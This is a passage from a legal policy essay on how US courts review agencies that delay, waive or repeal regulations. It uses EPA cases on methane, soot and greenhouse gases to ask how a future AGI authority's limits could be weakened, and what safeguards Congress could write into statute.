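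Coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, show how little explanation this can involve. In July 2025 EPA delayed new emission standards for them because it considered the deadlines infeasible. By October it had concluded that companies would not face significant immediate difficulties, and it withdrew the delay. In November the president exempted all of these ovens for two years, calling the original timetable impossible. Environmental groups sued, but the government argues that courts essentially can't review the president's decision.

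Delaying a limit can be just as effective as relaxing it. In July 2025 EPA gave oil and gas companies more time to meet methane limits without first asking for comments, and environmental groups sued. EPA took comments afterwards and issued a final rule in December, so the court dismissed the case as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to a delay for steel plants for the same reason. The judges wrote that even if EPA had wrongly skipped public comment, they "could provide no meaningful relief".

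The final rules can still be challenged. At an October 2026 hearing on the methane extension, D.C. Circuit judges seemed to doubt that EPA had acted properly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*. But by then the companies had received more than a year of relief, and an AI developer could complete a training run in less time than that.

An authority could also choose not to set a limit at all. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but not to do a better job in general. Even a claim that meets this test can take decades to reach a decision. Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* describes a pending case in which two environmental groups argue that EPA has unlawfully refused for 25 years to set standards for some incinerators.

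### When a court did review a refusal to act

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the main counterexample. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003. It thought it lacked the power, and said it would not act even if it had it, because the science was uncertain and regulation might interfere with the president's climate policy.

The Supreme Court held, five to four, that EPA had the power to regulate the gases and had refused for the wrong reasons. Justice Stevens distinguished *Heckler* because agencies refuse formal petitions for rules less often than they decline to enforce, and must explain each refusal publicly. The Clean Air Act required EPA to decide whether the gases endangered the public, and foreign policy was irrelevant to that question. Uncertainty could excuse EPA from deciding only if it was "so profound" that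 EPA could not make a reasoned judgment, and EPA then had to say so.

If Congress gave an AGI authority a similar duty, the authority couldn't avoid deciding whether a type of model was dangerous just because the decision was politically awkward. But the ruling in *Massachusetts* depended on EPA having that duty, and the Court did not order EPA to regulate anything. EPA made its endangerment finding in December 2009, ten years after the petition.

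### Who could sue?

A challenger also needs standing, and people who fear a small extra risk may have to quantify it. Opponents of a repeal would then face some of the same difficulty that the authority had in justifying the limit.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule allowing continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The D.C. Circuit first held that the group lacked standing, then changed its mind. It accepted that a person had about a one in 200,000 lifetime chance of getting skin cancer because of the rule. The group had nearly half a million members, so the rule would probably cause skin cancer in two or more of them. The group then lost on other grounds.

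A year later, the D.C. Circuit set a stricter test in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a challenge to a tyre-pressure warning rule that Public Citizen thought too weak. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, worried that almost anyone could sue over almost any safety rule if every increase in risk counted as an injury. He required challengers to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. He did not say how large either had to be. Public Citizen submitted more statistics, but the court dismissed the case in 2008.

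Someone challenging the repeal of an AGI limit could use the superforecasters' median from the 2022 tournament, about a 0.03 percent chance each year that AI kills a tenth of humanity. If the limit had been removing a tenth of that risk:

- 0.03% × 0.1 = 0.003 percentage points added to the yearly chance of the catastrophe
- 0.003% × 0.1 = 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000, added to each person's yearly chance of dying in it
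- 0.0003% × 45 years = about one in 7,400 over a working life

That is about 27 times the risk in the methyl bromide case. It might still fail Kavanaugh's test, because the repeal would increase the existing danger by only about a ninth, and each person's total chance of dying in the catastrophe would be about one in 740. The government would also object that the figures are forecasters' opinions. The firefighters in the 2026 asbestos case lost on standing even though they had cancer statistics.

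Challengers with money at stake would have a better chance of being allowed to sue. The insurers in *State Farm* stood to pay for injuries that airbags would have prevented. An insurer that covers cyberattacks might show that a repeal would increase the claims it pays. A company that tests AI models could show that it would lose customers, though it would also have to show that its interests are among those the statute protects. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge California's clean-car rules because those rules would probably reduce fuel sales.

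States are less certain to have standing. Massachusetts had standing in 2007 partly because rising seas threatened its coast, and the Court gave it "special solicitude" as a state. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states could not challenge federal priorities for arresting immigrants, even though they claimed the priorities cost them money.

### Repeal by memorandum

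In its April 2025 memorandum on "unlawful" regulations, the White House told agencies to repeal certain rules without public comment. It relied on the "good cause" exception, arguing that comment is "unnecessary" when a Supreme Court decision requires the repeal.

That might work for a rule that a court has already held unlawful, but the cases on the list mostly concerned other rules. In *Ohio*, the Court only suspended an EPA plan over a missing explanation, and did not find the plan's premises wrong. The White House fact sheet incorrectly says that the case "struck down" the plan after its scientific and policy premises had been shown to be wrong. *Ohio* was about whether EPA had justified its plan when it adopted it, and did not create a duty to repeal older rules. Yet the fact sheet concludes that agencies must repeal any rule whose "foundational assumptions have changed and are no longer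 defensible". It stretches *Michigan* in a similar way.

Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that an agency with a new view of the law usually still has to choose, for example, whether to repeal all or part of a rule, and therefore must seek public comment. *Regents* supports their argument. Just Security adds that courts treat comment as "unnecessary" only for routine changes that matter little to industry or the public. Repealing an AGI limit would hardly be a routine change of that kind.

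A 2026 D.C. Circuit decision, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, gives the government some support. The court excused an agency from explaining a change of policy more fully because it agreed that the law left the agency no choice. But the authority would have to persuade judges that its new reading of the law was correct, since *Loper Bright* ended deference to such readings.

Few agencies have followed the memorandum's approach. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* calls the Department of Energy an outlier. The department repealed a rule on showerheads because the president had ordered it to, and a rule on loans to minority-owned businesses because of a Supreme Court decision about university admissions.

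Agencies skip comment for other reasons much more often. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) counted 182 such rules among roughly 600 that six science agencies issued in the administration's first six months, or about 30 percent. The practice was already common. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 had no advance proposal. Many rules are routine, so the count alone doesn't show how often agencies abused the exception.

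An AGI authority might invoke the exception for rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function". In 2026 a trial judge in Washington refused to apply it to changes in immigration appeals, reasoning that the government's argument would exempt almost any immigration rule. The government has appealed.

### The greenhouse gas repeal

In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. When it proposed the repeal in August 2025, EPA argued that climate science was too uncertain, citing a report by five scientists the Department of Energy had chosen. A trial court later ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees by working with the group in secret and without a fair balance of views. EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule.

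EPA relied mainly on legal arguments instead. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution with direct local or regional effects. EPA also argues that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter, so regulating them would be costly and futile. The program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) objects that the claim about small emissions is itself a scientific conclusion.

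Relying on a legal argument helps EPA avoid the more detailed explanation that *Fox* requires when an agency contradicts its earlier findings. If the courts accept EPA's reading, later administrations also won't be able to regulate these gases under the Act. But judges will interpret the statute for themselves, and EPA has to overcome *Massachusetts v. EPA*. None of the five justices in that majority is still on the Court, so EPA may hope that the current justices will narrow or overrule the decision.

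Health and environmental groups, 24 states and others have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. Some of them also petitioned EPA to reconsider because it had relied on modelling it never made public. In June they gave notice that they would sue EPA for ignoring those petitions, which started a 180-day waiting period (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

On 5 October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. It held that the young people who had asked for the suspension did not meet the "stringent" requirements. It also refused to pause the case while EPA considered the petitions, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for written arguments. The repeal therefore remains in force while the judges decide whether it is lawful, which will probably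 take until well into 2027.

### The soot standard

EPA was less successful when it tried to get rid of its 2024 soot standard through the courts. The rule had lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. States and industry groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit heard arguments in December 2024, while EPA was still defending the rule. Under the next president, EPA said it would write a replacement, but in November 2025 it joined the challengers and asked the judges to cancel the rule.

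EPA now argued that it should have completed a "thorough review" of the science before tightening the limit. The Clean Air Act requires such a review every five years, but also lets EPA revise a standard sooner. The D.C. Circuit held in June 2026 that an early revision doesn't need a full review (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The court upheld the standard and denied EPA's request to cancel it.

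An AGI authority therefore couldn't count on ending a limit by switching sides in court. Other judges have also been reluctant to allow this. In September 2025 the Eighth Circuit refused to cancel an SEC rule that the agency no longer supported, and in January 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to cancel parts of a drinking-water rule before it had fully considered the case.

The soot ruling could still help EPA loosen the standard. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out that EPA now knows it can reconsider the standard without a thorough review. EPA has also not taken the next step of identifying the areas that violate the new limit, and states and environmental groups sued over this in April. Until EPA acts, those areas don't have to prepare new plans to reduce their pollution.

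### Does judicial review favour loosening?

The best argument that courts would let an authority relax limits at will starts with standing to sue, which a regulated company can almost always show but people exposed to a slightly higher risk often can't. Officials who want to tighten a rule usually have to issue a new one, which courts can review, but they can loosen a rule by declining to enforce it, granting waivers or postponing deadlines. The risks of error are also unequal, because a court that wrongly suspends a repeal sets a company back some months, while one that wrongly leaves the repeal in force may allow a developer to train a dangerous model.

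However, courts apply the same test to a repeal as to a new rule, and an agency that repeals a rule must address its own earlier evidence. An AGI authority that had defended its limit in court would have spent years assembling reasons to fear advanced AI, which opponents could quote against a repeal. Agencies lost most challenges in Trump's first term, and EPA couldn't get the soot standard cancelled even after siding with the challengers.

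Both arguments are right, but about different actions. Courts make a formal repeal slow and fairly risky, but they usually can't do much about a rule that officials keep but don't enforce. Overall, this favours loosening, especially where a short gap in protection could cause harm. A repeal rushed through without public comment would probably lose in court, while one that considered narrower options and explained any change in the facts would probably survive about two times in three under a broadly worded statute.

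A licensing requirement written into the statute would change this balance, because the ban would stay in place until the authority took a formal, reviewable step to let a company proceed. The authority could still fail to punish a company that trained without a licence, and only someone with standing could challenge a licence that it granted too easily.

### What Congress could add

Congress can forbid an agency to weaken its own rules. A law on household appliances, for example, bars the Department of Energy from lowering efficiency standards it has already set. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on this ban to stop the department from replacing a standard for air conditioners with a weaker one.

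An absolute ban on weakening AI limits would be risky, because the first limits may turn out to be too strict or to rely on a measure of capability that stops being useful. Congress could instead let the authority relax a limit only after finding, on substantial evidence, that doing so would not significantly increase the chance of a catastrophe. That would put the burden of uncertainty on the officials who want to loosen the limit. Congress should also define how the authority measures capability, because officials could otherwise weaken a limit by changing a definition.

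Statutory deadlines address inaction because courts can order an agency to meet them. Agencies often miss deadlines anyway, so a statute can specify what happens if they do. In 1984 Congress told EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and provided that land disposal of untreated waste would be banned if EPA was late. An AI statute could likewise keep a strict limit in force until the authority replaced it.

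Citizen-suit provisions let private people sue a company that breaks the law, or an agency that fails to perform a required duty. They address the problem in *Heckler* most directly, because they let someone else enforce a rule when the agency won't. But the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that Congress can't excuse plaintiffs from showing a concrete injury. Congress could make an injury easier to show by requiring developers to publish safety reports, since courts have accepted that people are injured when they are denied information the law entitles them to see.

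Congress should also be careful about who can grant waivers. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the president, so a court couldn't use the Act's *State Farm* test to review a presidential waiver. If the statute instead gave the power to the authority and required written reasons for each waiver, a court could apply that test.

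None of this would bind a later Congress, which could repeal the statute. Congress can also cancel an individual rule under the Congressional Review Act with simple majorities and the president's signature, and courts can hear almost no challenges to the cancellation. It cancelled one rule under the Act before 2017, 16 in 2017 and three in 2021, mostly rules from the last months of the previous administration. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that in 2025 it also cancelled decisions that were years old.
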